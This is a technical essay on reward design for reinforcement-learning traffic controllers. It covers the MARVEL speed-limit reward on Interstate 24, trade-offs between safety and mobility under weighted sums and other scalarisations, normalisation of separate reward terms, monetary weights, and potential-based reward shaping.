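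The mobility term is 0 when traffic is standing still and 1 at 70 mph or more. Zhang and colleagues made it exponential so that the reward would be more sensitive to differences between the available speed limits. Each additional 10 mph is therefore worth more than the last, which is an odd way to measure mobility. Speeding traffic up from 10 to 20 mph saves a driver 3 minutes per mile and raises the weighted reward by about 0.05. Going from 60 to 70 mph saves only about 9 seconds per mile but raises it by about 0.11.

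The formula for this term uses the measured speed, not the posted limit, although the paper describes the term as encouraging high limits in free-flowing traffic. Raising a sign from 60 to 70 therefore increases the term only if drivers speed up. In training, only 5% of drivers complied with the limits. Their influence may be larger than that because, as the deployment paper points out, drivers who obey the limit hold back those behind them. Even so, one sign on a four-lane highway is unlikely to change the average speed much within a minute.

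The safety term depends only on what the signs display. The agent receives the downstream limit before it sets a sign's limit, so it can always avoid the penalty, and it can earn the bonus even if no driver slows down. This makes the term much easier to learn than one that depends on how thousands of drivers behave.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the next sign downstream shows 40 and traffic at this sign is moving at 60 mph. Traffic is above 35 mph, so the adaptability term is zero whatever the sign posts. The mobility term is 0.79, or 0.39 after weighting. If the measured speed doesn't change within the step, the five choices earn these weighted rewards:

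| Limit posted | Adaptability | Mobility | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.3*b* | 0.39 + 0.3*b* |
| 60 | 0 | 0.39 | −1.2 | −0.81 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.39 | −1.8 | −1.41 |

The best choice is 50. The mobility term does not affect this choice because it is the same in every row. Posting 70 lowers the reward by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points, while the weighted mobility term is at most 0.5.

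Agents maximise the return, not just the next reward, so a high limit could still be worthwhile if it sped up traffic for long enough. Raising the speed from 60 to 70 mph would add about 0.11 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues use, the higher speed would have to last 19 steps to make up for a single penalty of 1.8. The agents choose limits about once a minute in training, so that is about 19 minutes, and an agent would receive the penalty again every minute that its sign kept showing 70.

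A term's *effective weight* is its influence in practice, which depends on its size, range and frequency as well as its stated weight. The largest weighted penalty for adaptability is 2.0. For safety it is 2.4, which occurs when a sign posts 70 behind one showing 30. The weighted mobility term varies by at most 0.5. So although mobility has the largest stated weight, it doesn't have the largest effective weight, at least while the agents still make mistakes that incur these penalties. Once the agents learn to avoid those mistakes, the penalties become rare and changes in traffic speed account for more of the variation in reward.

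Zhang and colleagues selected the weights by a hyperparameter search, trying various settings and keeping ones that worked well. The 0.5 therefore performed well with these particular formulas, but it doesn't mean that they valued mobility more than safety.

### Why one case earns nothing

The tail of a queue shows most clearly how the three terms work together. In this invented example, sign 1 is the farthest downstream, and the queue reaches back past sign 2.

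| Sign | Traffic speed | Limit posted | Weighted mobility | Weighted safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mph | 30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 mph | 30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 mph | 40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 mph | 50 | 0.41 | 0.3*b* |
| 5 | 66 mph | 60 | 0.46 | 0.3*b* |
| 6 | 68 mph | 70 | 0.48 | 0.3*b* |

Signs 1 and 2 post 30 because any other limit would reduce the reward by 2.0 points, and the safety term spreads the slowdown over the signs behind them. Signs 2 and 3 each follow a sign showing 30. A sign in that position can post 30 or 40 without receiving a bonus or a penalty. Zhang and colleagues left this case neutral to reduce conflict between the terms and the risk of unintended behaviour.

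If posting 40 earned the usual bonus here, sign 2, with traffic at 25 mph, would receive conflicting signals: both the bonus and the adaptability penalty for posting 40. If posting 30 earned the bonus, sign 3 would receive it for posting 30 in traffic moving at 50 mph. Sign 4 could then do the same, and the low limit could spread upstream for miles.

Sign 3 gets no bonus for posting either 30 or 40, so only the mobility term makes their rewards differ, and the difference is small. In simulation, the trained signs nevertheless posted intermediate limits at the tails of queues.

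The neutral case doesn't remove every conflict. At the front of a queue, just before a merge, traffic may be crawling while the next sign downstream shows 70. The safety term adds a bonus for posting 70, while the adaptability term deducts a weighted 2.0 points for posting anything but 30. Posting 30 earns more as long as the weighted bonus is less than 2.0.

### What changed from the 2023 version

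MARVEL replaced a simpler system by the same group, described in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Scale Variable Speed Limit Control* (2023). That system could post only 30, 50 or 70 mph, so every reduction was at least 20 mph and broke the step-down rule.

Its reward had four terms: adaptability, safety, mobility and a penalty for breaking the step-down rule. Zhang and colleagues intended both the safety term and the penalty to reduce differences in speed along the road, but later concluded that having both was redundant. Of the two, MARVEL keeps only the penalty. The jaywalking term in Melbourne overlapped with the delay term in a similar way, since both rewarded mostly the same thing. Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. If a sudden drop in the limit lowers two terms at once, the effective weight on safety is larger than the weight on either term.

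Some of the 2023 rewards were global, meaning they measured more than a sign's own surroundings. Zhang and colleagues also removed these because they found the agents performed better with local terms alone.

The older system already reduced speed variation, but it slightly increased delay. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024), the system cut speed variation by 32.7% and increased total delay by 5% in a simulation where 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the highway each hour. With 1,950 vehicles, it cut speed variation by 30.8% and increased delay by 6.5%. A third test, with 1,750 vehicles, produced too little congestion to evaluate.

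MARVEL reduced speed variation more, but that doesn't show that its reward is better, because Zhang and colleagues also changed the available limits, the observations and the order of decisions, and tested MARVEL in different traffic.

### Local or shared rewards

With local rewards, only the sign that breaks the step-down rule receives the penalty. If eight signs shared the sum of their rewards, a penalty of 1.8 for one sign would lower the reward of all eight, and it would be mixed with the other seven signs' rewards from the same minute.

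The drawback of local rewards is that they can work against mobility. A sign that slows drivers a mile before a busy merge may keep the merge flowing, but its own detector registers only the slower traffic, while the faster traffic counts toward another sign's reward. A sign trained on local rewards therefore earns little reward for slowing drivers early, even if doing so would shorten everyone's trip.

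*Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* studies an 18-km expressway in Changchun, combining speed limits for individual lanes with signals that control how many cars enter from each ramp. Holding cars on a ramp lengthens the queue there but lets traffic on the main road move faster and merge more safely. A ramp signal rewarded only for shortening its own queue would let the cars through. The study's shared four-term reward also counts speed and safety on the main road.

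The safety terms also differ. The Changchun study predicts the risk of collisions between vehicles entering and leaving the expressway, using a formula based on data from ordinary traffic detectors. It rejects time to collision as a measure because nobody can measure it across a whole network in real time, and because speed limits and ramp signals cannot control the gaps between individual cars. MARVEL's safety term needs no risk model, but it doesn't account for how dangerous the traffic is, so a step from 70 to 60 earns the same bonus on a quiet road as in dense truck traffic.

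The Changchun system may make it easier to tell which agent's actions led to a shared reward, because it gives the agents less to decide. A planner calculates the basic speed limits and ramp rates using a mathematical model that predicts traffic, and the learning agents only adjust them. The study therefore doesn't show how well a shared reward would work for agents that, like MARVEL's, choose the limits on their own.

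### What happened in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained signs on a simulated 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24. Scenario A had two merges that caused congestion, and 5% of drivers complied with the limits. Scenarios B and C each had one such merge and less traffic, with compliance of 50% in B and 100% in C. Each result is an average over 10 simulated three-hour periods.

For safety, they measured the variation between the speeds at neighbouring detectors where traffic was slowing down, dividing the standard deviation of the two speeds by their mean. If traffic goes from 60 mph at one detector to 30 at the next, the mean is 45, the standard deviation is 15 and the result is 0.33. They averaged only the values above 0.1, so the average reflects how sharp the larger slowdowns are, not how many there are.

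The measure of mobility was queue length, the length of road on which traffic was moving at less than 35 mph. The table gives the longest queue as a multiple of the longest queue without control. Speed matching is the rule-based system that Interstate 24 previously used. It posts a limit close to the slowest speed nearby and raises the limit by 10 mph at each sign further upstream.

| Scenario | Drivers complying | Control | Speed variation | Longest queue (no control = 1) |
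|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | None | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| A | 5% | Speed matching | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| A | 5% | MARVEL | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| B | 50% | None | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| B | 50% | Speed matching | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| B | 50% | MARVEL | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| C | 100% | None | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| C | 100% | Speed matching | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| C | 100% | MARVEL | 0.15 | 4.1 |

MARVEL reduced speed variation by more than half in every scenario. This is better evidence of safety than a high score on the safety term would be, because the safety term depends only on the posted limits, while speed variation is calculated from the speeds people drove. In scenario A, variation fell this much even though only one driver in 20 complied. Those drivers must have slowed many others, so a series of signs can have a large effect on speed, although a single sign has little.

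Queues were shortest with no control in all three scenarios. Zhang and colleagues had expected this because their simulated highway has no capacity drop, so slowing drivers upstream can't prevent a loss of throughput and a speed limit can only add delay. This conflict between safety and mobility may be weaker on a real highway. The simulation also leaves out the delay that drivers avoid when there are fewer crashes.

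MARVEL had clearly better mobility than speed matching, with little or no loss of safety. In scenario B, MARVEL was as good on speed variation and much better on queues, so speed matching was not on the Pareto front there. In the other two scenarios, speed variation was 0.01 lower with speed matching.

The paper's headline figures are a 63.4% improvement in safety over no control and a 58.6% improvement in mobility over speed matching. Both match the results for scenario B, in which half of all drivers comply. In scenario A, where compliance is as low as Zhang and colleagues expected on the real road, MARVEL's longest queue was only 14% shorter than with speed matching.

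Higher compliance made queues longer under both systems. This may be partly because the measure counts any traffic below 35 mph as a queue, so if every driver obeys a limit of 30, even an empty road has a queue. The adaptability term can then keep the limit at 30, because the agent loses 2.0 points for posting a higher limit while traffic is moving at 30. Raising the limit would increase the total reward within several minutes if traffic sped up, but the agents trained with 5% compliance, so they had little opportunity to learn this. Speed matching has the same weakness, since it copies speeds that its own limits have lowered.

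Zhang and colleagues attribute MARVEL's shorter queues partly to the reward's emphasis on mobility. Judging from the formulas, the safety bonus could also explain them, because it encourages signs to post the highest limit allowed and so to return to 70 as soon as the signs ahead do. Retraining the agents without the mobility term would help separate the two explanations.

Changing the training method also shifted the balance somewhat from safety toward mobility, even though the reward weights stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues trained another set of agents without the shared network that estimates the return from information about all the signs. In scenario A, these agents failed to post 30 in congestion about 55 times per run, compared with 19 for MARVEL. Their speed variation was also higher, at 0.21, but their longest queue was slightly shorter.

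Without action masking, even MARVEL broke the step-down rule about once per run in scenario A and twice in scenario C, although the penalties were several times larger than the largest possible mobility reward. The version in the table never broke the rule, because masking removed the forbidden limits from each sign's options. Masking had almost no effect on speed variation or queues.

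## How do weights decide which objective the controller favours?

A weighted sum fixes how much mobility makes up for a loss of safety. With a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on mobility, giving up one point of safety raises the total whenever it gains more than 1.5 points of mobility. Training searches for the policy with the highest total. Because the trade-off rate is the same on a dangerous road as on a safe one, some sensible compromises don't get the highest total under any weights.

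### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose an engineer has three policies for an intersection and scores each from 0 to 1 on safety and on mobility. The fast policy gets 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for mobility, the cautious policy gets 1.0 and 0.2, and the balanced policy gets 0.55 for both. If safety has weight $w$ and mobility has weight $1-w$, the totals are $1-0.8w$ for fast, $0.2+0.8w$ for cautious and 0.55 for balanced.

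| Safety weight | Fast | Cautious | Balanced | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.760 | 0.440 | 0.550 | Fast |
| 0.49 | 0.608 | 0.592 | 0.550 | Fast |
| 0.51 | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.550 | Cautious |
| 0.70 | 0.440 | 0.760 | 0.550 | Cautious |

As the safety weight rises, the controller keeps choosing the fast policy until the weight passes 0.5. It then switches to the cautious policy, and mobility falls from 1.0 to 0.2. It never chooses the balanced policy, even though that policy is on the Pareto front because neither of the others beats it on both objectives.

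A graph with safety on the horizontal axis and mobility on the vertical one shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on the ratio of the weights. If this line moves in from the top right corner without tilting, the first policy it touches has the highest total. The straight segment between fast and cautious passes through (0.6, 0.6), and balanced lies below it, so the line always reaches fast or cautious first. If better training raises balanced to (0.65, 0.65), it lies above the segment and has the highest total for safety weights between about 0.44 and 0.56.

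Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, use the term *convex hull* for the policies that are optimal for at least one set of weights. Their example is a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. If the mixed site holds too little of each mineral, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. The owner may still prefer it because it serves both groups of clients. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, had already argued that scalarisation is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies, and supplied three test problems with known fronts.

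In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested a weighted sum of the objectives on a small game in which a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The game has ten Pareto-optimal policies, one per treasure. Across 11 settings of the weights, the weighted sum found only the two policies at the extremes. Seven settings gave one and four gave the other.

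A weighted sum favours compromises if the front bulges outward but not if it caves inward, and nobody knows in advance which shape a real intersection's front has. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found that the results of scalarisation depend heavily on this shape. They also note that it is hard to find weights that cover the whole front. Trying weights in steps of 0.1 took them 11 training runs for two objectives and 64 for three.

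### Mixing two policies

Missing the balanced policy matters less if the engineer can mix the other two. Running the fast policy on a random half of days and the cautious one on the rest averages 0.6 on both objectives, compared with 0.55 for the balanced policy. Roijers and colleagues show that for every policy on the Pareto front, some mixture of policies from the convex hull does at least as well on average.

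Training on a weighted sum won't produce the mixture, however. At a safety weight of 0.5, the fast policy, the cautious policy and every mixture of them score 0.6, and at any other weight one of the two pure policies scores highest. Someone therefore has to train both policies and choose the proportions. The controller must also keep to one policy for a whole day or rush hour. If it picked a new one at random every few seconds, the cautious policy would start from the queues and speeds left by the fast one, and the results could be far from the average of the two.

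Whether a good average is enough depends on who is judging the result. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a traveller who wants a good balance over many journeys and one who wants it on each journey. A road agency that counts crashes per year is concerned with the balance over many journeys. A commuter who has to be at work by nine needs it on each journey, because a faster trip tomorrow doesn't help today. Roijers and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where deciding by coin toss may be unethical. Residents might similarly object to a signal that runs its more dangerous policy on randomly chosen days.

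### Rules that can select a compromise

Other rules for combining objectives can pick the balanced policy directly. One rule is to require a safety score of at least 0.5 and then maximise mobility. This excludes the fast policy and selects the balanced one, which has better mobility than the cautious one. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since raising it to 0.6 leaves only the cautious policy.

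Strict priority ranks policies by safety alone and uses mobility only to break ties, so it picks the cautious policy here. It would also give up half of all mobility for 0.001 more safety, a difference that may be due to chance when the safety score comes from a noisy simulation. Van Moffaert and colleagues mention earlier work that relaxes this rule by combining an order of priority with minimum thresholds.

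*Chebyshev scalarisation* measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point and counts only the worst weighted shortfall. With an ideal of 1 on both objectives, a safety score $S$ and a mobility score $M$, the shortfall is

$$D = \max\big(w_s(1-S),\; w_m(1-M)\big)$$

and the policy with the smallest $D$ wins. With equal weights, fast and cautious both have a shortfall of 0.40, and balanced has 0.225. Balanced in fact wins for any safety weight between 0.36 and 0.64. In the treasure game, Van Moffaert and colleagues found eight of the ten optimal policies this way. In a harder game with three objectives and 64 weight settings, they found 38 policies that no other policy in the result beat on every objective, compared with 25 for the weighted sum.

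An engineer can't put this formula directly into the reward, because its scores for individual steps don't add up to its score for the total return. Suppose the ideal return is 3 on each objective, one step earns 0 for safety and 3 for mobility, and the next earns 3 and 0. The totals are 3 and 3, which is ideal. But if the formula scores each step separately, each falls 3 short on one objective, and the agent is penalised twice. Van Moffaert and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate estimate of the return for each objective and combine the estimates when it picks an action. Even then, as Shah and Jeewa point out, training isn't guaranteed to end at a Pareto-optimal policy.

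### Two ends of the range on a simulated road network

Afifah and Guo trained one speed-limit agent for mobility alone and another for safety alone, which amounts to safety weights of 0 and 1. Drivers in their simulated network choose between two routes. The agent sets the speed limit on one link of the first route, and the limit on all other roads stays at 40 mph. The safety score is the sum of the logarithms of times to collision, so a higher score is safer. The travel-time total adds each vehicle's current travel time again at every step, so it is far larger than the actual time spent driving.

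| Controller | Travel-time total (millions) | Safety score (thousands) | Drivers on the controlled route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 91.9 | 953 | 49% |
| Agent trained for mobility | 65.8 | 915 | 64% |
| Agent trained for safety | 134.9 | 1,002 | 26% |

The mobility agent cut total travel time by 28% but lowered the safety score by 4%. The safety agent raised the safety score by 5% but increased total travel time by 47%. Both worked largely by moving drivers from one route to the other. In a sample of 15 runs, the mobility agent posted speeds of 60 to 65 mph and drew drivers onto its link, while the safety agent posted speeds of 30 to 35 mph at busy times and drove them away. The mobility agent's runs averaged 83 emergency brakings and the safety agent's averaged 15, a far larger gap than the one between their safety scores.

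Afifah and Guo trained each agent for a single objective and left combined rewards to future work, so the safety and travel-time gains given earlier must come from different agents. Neither agent improved both objectives, so the earlier conclusion that the uncontrolled network was off the Pareto front doesn't follow from those gains.

Judging by the table, leaving the limit alone can be the best of the three options for a narrow range of weights. A mixture of the two agents with the same safety score as no control would have a travel-time total of about 95.7 million, 4% more than no control. No control therefore lies slightly beyond the line between the two agents, as the improved balanced policy does. An agent trained on both objectives at once might well do better than no control.

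### Why a stated weight can mislead

Adding Afifah and Guo's two measures with equal weights would give travel time about 800 times as much influence as safety, because the two agents differ by about 69 million seconds in total travel time and by about 87,000 in safety score. Measuring time in minutes would reduce that ratio to about 13, with the same weights.

A term's range matters more than its average. If mobility always scores between 0.90 and 0.95, it adds a lot to every total but can change the ranking of two policies only when their safety terms are nearly equal. The mobility term in the Interstate 24 reward also had too narrow a range.

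Rare events have less influence because the agent maximises its average reward. Suppose the reward subtracts 50 points for a crash, and a crash follows one decision in 100,000. Preventing every crash is then worth 0.0005 points per decision. A change that adds 0.001 points of mobility per decision is worth twice as much, so the agent gets a higher average reward by making that change and accepting the crashes.

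Discounting further reduces the influence of late events. Afifah and Guo tried discount factors from 0.85 to 0.95 and chose 0.9. If a queue builds up slowly and a driver runs into the back of it 50 steps after the decision that caused it, a 100-point penalty counts for only half a point at that value when the agent decides, compared with 61 points at 0.99. Mobility terms usually respond sooner, so a low discount factor tends to favour them.

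Some terms are also easier to learn than others, and weights may not make up for that. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its answers under a set length. Keeping answers short was much easier. When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

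Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With their own training method, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A traffic reward could similarly count throughput only in steps without a near miss, but whether this would help is untested.

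### Normalising each term

Engineers often try to remove differences in scale by normalising each term, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. PopArt, a method that van Hasselt and colleagues published in 2016, does this for an agent's estimates of the return. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation, trains the neural network on the normalised returns, and corrects the network's last layer whenever the scale changes so that earlier predictions stay valid. To make safety and mobility comparable in scale, the network needs a separate estimate for each, normalised separately.

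Normalising only the sum doesn't solve the problem. Language-model training often does this. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program subtracts the group's mean from each answer's total reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues show that this loses information when there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. In a group of two answers, if one earns neither reward and the other earns one, their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. The scores are the same if the second answer earns both rewards.

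*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large training signals. This can happen with safety and mobility. If one run scores 0.90 for safety and 0.10 for mobility, and another scores 0.10 and 0.91, the totals are 1.00 and 1.01, but after normalisation the difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1 would.

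A large fixed crash penalty would shrink the differences in mobility scores when rewards are divided by their standard deviation. *SLIC* (2026), which trains language models to design circuits, notes that penalties for invalid designs can account for most of the variation in a group and squeeze together the scores of the valid ones. If one simulated run in ten has a crash and loses 50 points, the standard deviation is about 15, so two crash-free runs that differ by a full point are only about 0.07 apart after the division.

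The remedy in both cases is to normalise each term before applying the weights:

$$A = w_s\,\frac{r_s-\mu_s}{\sigma_s} + w_m\,\frac{r_m-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each term within the group. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a small language model that calls software tools, normalising each term separately raised mean accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8% and the mean share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

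Normalisation changes how much each term counts relative to the others, and the change is drastic for rare events. A crash scores −3 after normalisation if one run in ten has a crash, but about −32 if one run in a thousand does. Each remaining crash therefore counts for more as the agent gets safer, even though the weight stays the same. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of normalisation as fragile for rewards that are yes-or-no, skewed or prone to outliers, as most safety terms are. It proposes sorting the scores, compressing the gaps between them and mapping them onto a bounded scale, so that one extreme value can't dominate.

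*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when objectives are normalised separately, two results with the same weighted total can push training in different directions. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the total alone does not show which objective did well. It is a drawback for an engineer who chose the weights to set a specific trade-off, such as how many seconds of delay to accept for each near miss avoided, because the agent no longer trains on that trade-off.

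### Reading the exchange rate

Without normalisation, an engineer can work out what a set of weights implies before training. The invented policies A, B and C in the first table had 4, 7 and 12 near misses an hour and average delays of 52, 41 and 35 seconds. If each hourly near miss counts as much as $k$ seconds of average delay, B is best for any $k$ between 1.2 and 3.7, C is best below that range, and A is best above it. An engineer who would never accept 12 near misses an hour has to set $k$ above 1.2.

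Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a test for rewards that involve risk. It compares three outcomes: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. For a self-driving car, these are staying parked, completing the trip and crashing halfway. The test finds the probability of success $p$ at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the default:

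$$G_{parked} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

where $G$ is the return, without discounting. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a 10-km trip earns 100, and a crash halfway earns 50 for the distance covered minus a penalty of 200, or −150. Then $p$ is 0.6, which means three successful trips for every two crashes. The car covers 40 km for those two crashes, so under this reward driving beats staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 20 km.

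Knox and colleagues could apply this test to nine published rewards, and seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. None of the nine required driving as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would still favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

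One reason for such small penalties is that a realistic one may teach an untrained agent that not moving is best, so that it never practises driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They also found a less deliberate cause, trial and error. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted the weights or terms this way until the agent behaved acceptably.

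Hayes and colleagues describe adjusting the weights until a policy is acceptable as a semi-blind process. Doubling a weight does not necessarily double its effect, and an engineer who stops at the first acceptable policy does not learn what other policies were available. They cite two studies of a clutch that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, but the second tried several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies.

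The test also works for traffic signals, with the current timing plan as the safe default. Suppose a signal agent loses 1 point per second for each queued vehicle and 20 points for each near miss. It should then accept one more near miss if that saves five drivers a little over 4 seconds each in the queue. Suppose also, as an invented figure, that one near miss in 10,000 ends in a crash. The reward then equates a crash with 200,000 vehicle-seconds of queueing, or about 56 vehicle-hours.

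### Weights from official prices

A designer can express every term of the reward in money instead of adjusting weights by trial and error, as Knox and colleagues propose for self-driving cars. Fuel and repairs already have prices, and governments have put a price on the risk of death, called the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million risk of dying is worth $11.60 to each person who faces it, which is different from what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

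To compare this with mobility, the designer also needs a value for travel time. At an assumed $20 per vehicle-hour, preventing one death is worth 580,000 hours of delay. On a highway with 100,000 vehicles a day, delaying every vehicle by one minute would cost about $12 million a year, slightly more than the value of preventing one death. A speed-limit policy that adds a minute to every trip would have to prevent about one death a year, or an equivalent number of injuries, to be worthwhile.

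Fixed prices suit a weighted sum because they set a constant exchange rate between objectives. But costs as uneven as those in the second Melbourne study are hard to learn from, and normalising them would remove the relative values that the prices set. The designer also has to estimate how many near misses lead to a death or injury, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the weight on safety tenfold.

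Other objections concern the idea of weighting itself. Hayes and colleagues note that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical and economic considerations in a single number. They also argue that engineers shouldn't set such trade-offs, since the decision belongs to those accountable for it, such as a government. Roijers and colleagues add that people find it harder to quantify a hypothetical trade-off than to choose between actual alternatives.

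A reward expressed as a sum of money also leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. If a timing plan saves drivers time worth $1,000 a day but adds expected pedestrian injuries valued at $900 a day, the reward rises by $100 a day. A designer can give pedestrian injuries a higher weight or set a separate limit on them, but official prices alone don't determine how high the weight or limit should be.

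These are good reasons to be careful with official prices, but weights chosen by trial and error also imply a price for injury. In the signal example, a crash counted as much as 56 hours of queueing. At $20 an hour, that values a crash at about $1,100, which hardly any road agency would defend in public.

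## Which changes to a reward only speed up learning, and which change the goal?

Changing the weights can change which policy earns the highest return. Engineers also add rewards to help an untrained agent learn good behaviour sooner. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can change the best policy by accident. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known case in which an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received a small extra reward for staying balanced, and it learned to ride in circles because collecting that reward indefinitely gave a higher return than reaching the goal.

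### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its usual reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

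where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same whatever potential the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over $T$ steps, writing $\Phi_t$ for the potential at step $t$:

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) + \cdots = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi_0$, which is the same for every policy because the agent has not yet acted. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

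Suppose the potential is minus the number of queued vehicles and γ is 0.99. If the queue falls from 20 to 12, the agent receives 20 − 0.99 × 12 = 8.12. If the queue then grows back to 20, the agent receives 12 − 0.99 × 20 = −7.80. After discounting, the two add up to 0.398, the same as if the queue had stayed at 20, so the agent earns nothing extra by letting a queue build up in order to clear it again.

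The theorem holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the training and the potential is zero wherever a run ends for good. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the final potential is not zero. An agent can end its run in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped reward makes the state with no reward the better choice. In traffic, this problem usually arises when a simulation stops after a fixed time with vehicles still queued. With 5-second steps and γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the final potential to less than 0.1% of its value after an hour, so the error matters mainly in short runs.

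Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this claim is qualified. A bonus of another form may well leave the best policy unchanged at a particular intersection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

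### Several objectives, several agents

When safety and mobility are separate objectives, the designer can shape each with its own potential or shape their weighted sum. Mannion and colleagues prove that the Pareto front contains the same policies either way. Shaping the objectives separately moves every policy's safety return by one constant and its mobility return by another, so the front shifts without changing shape. This kind of shaping therefore can't help a weighted sum reach a compromise where the front curves inward.

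Their experiments support this. In the submarine game from the previous section, agents trained on weighted sums found the same two of the ten optimal policies whether they had a good potential, a poor one or none. In a version of the game whose front bulges outward, they found all ten in each case. The good potential made learning faster and the poor one made it slower.

With several agents, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the set of *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. However, it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. For example, in Mannion and colleagues' study of nine agents that scheduled power generators, shaping changed the best combinations of cost and emissions that the agents found. Similarly, the choice of potential might affect whether two neighbouring traffic signals learn to prioritise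 the main road or the side streets.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do for safety. If the original reward measures only delay, and a designer adds the risk of near misses as a potential, the best policy is still the one with the least delay. To make the final policy safer, a safety term has to change the goal.

### The same best policy can be harder to learn

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as setting the agent's initial estimates of the return from each state to the potential. If those estimates are poor, the agent needs time to correct them.

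Adding rewards based on a potential can also make training more dangerous. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The potentials were zero where a run ended and negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava raised the potential. Halfway along the path, that step earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole run whether it ends in lava or at the goal, but an untrained agent hasn't learned that yet.

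A traffic simulation that stops at a crash could have the same flaw. If the potential is the negative of the queue length, a crash with 20 vehicles waiting immediately adds 20 to the agent's reward.

### Rewarding the fall in waiting time

Many signal controllers receive a reward for reducing waiting time instead of a penalty for its level. An early one, in *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control* (2016), used the change in total delay between actions, so that the reward could be positive as well as negative. A later version, from *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020), is

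$$r_t = W_t - W_{t+1}$$

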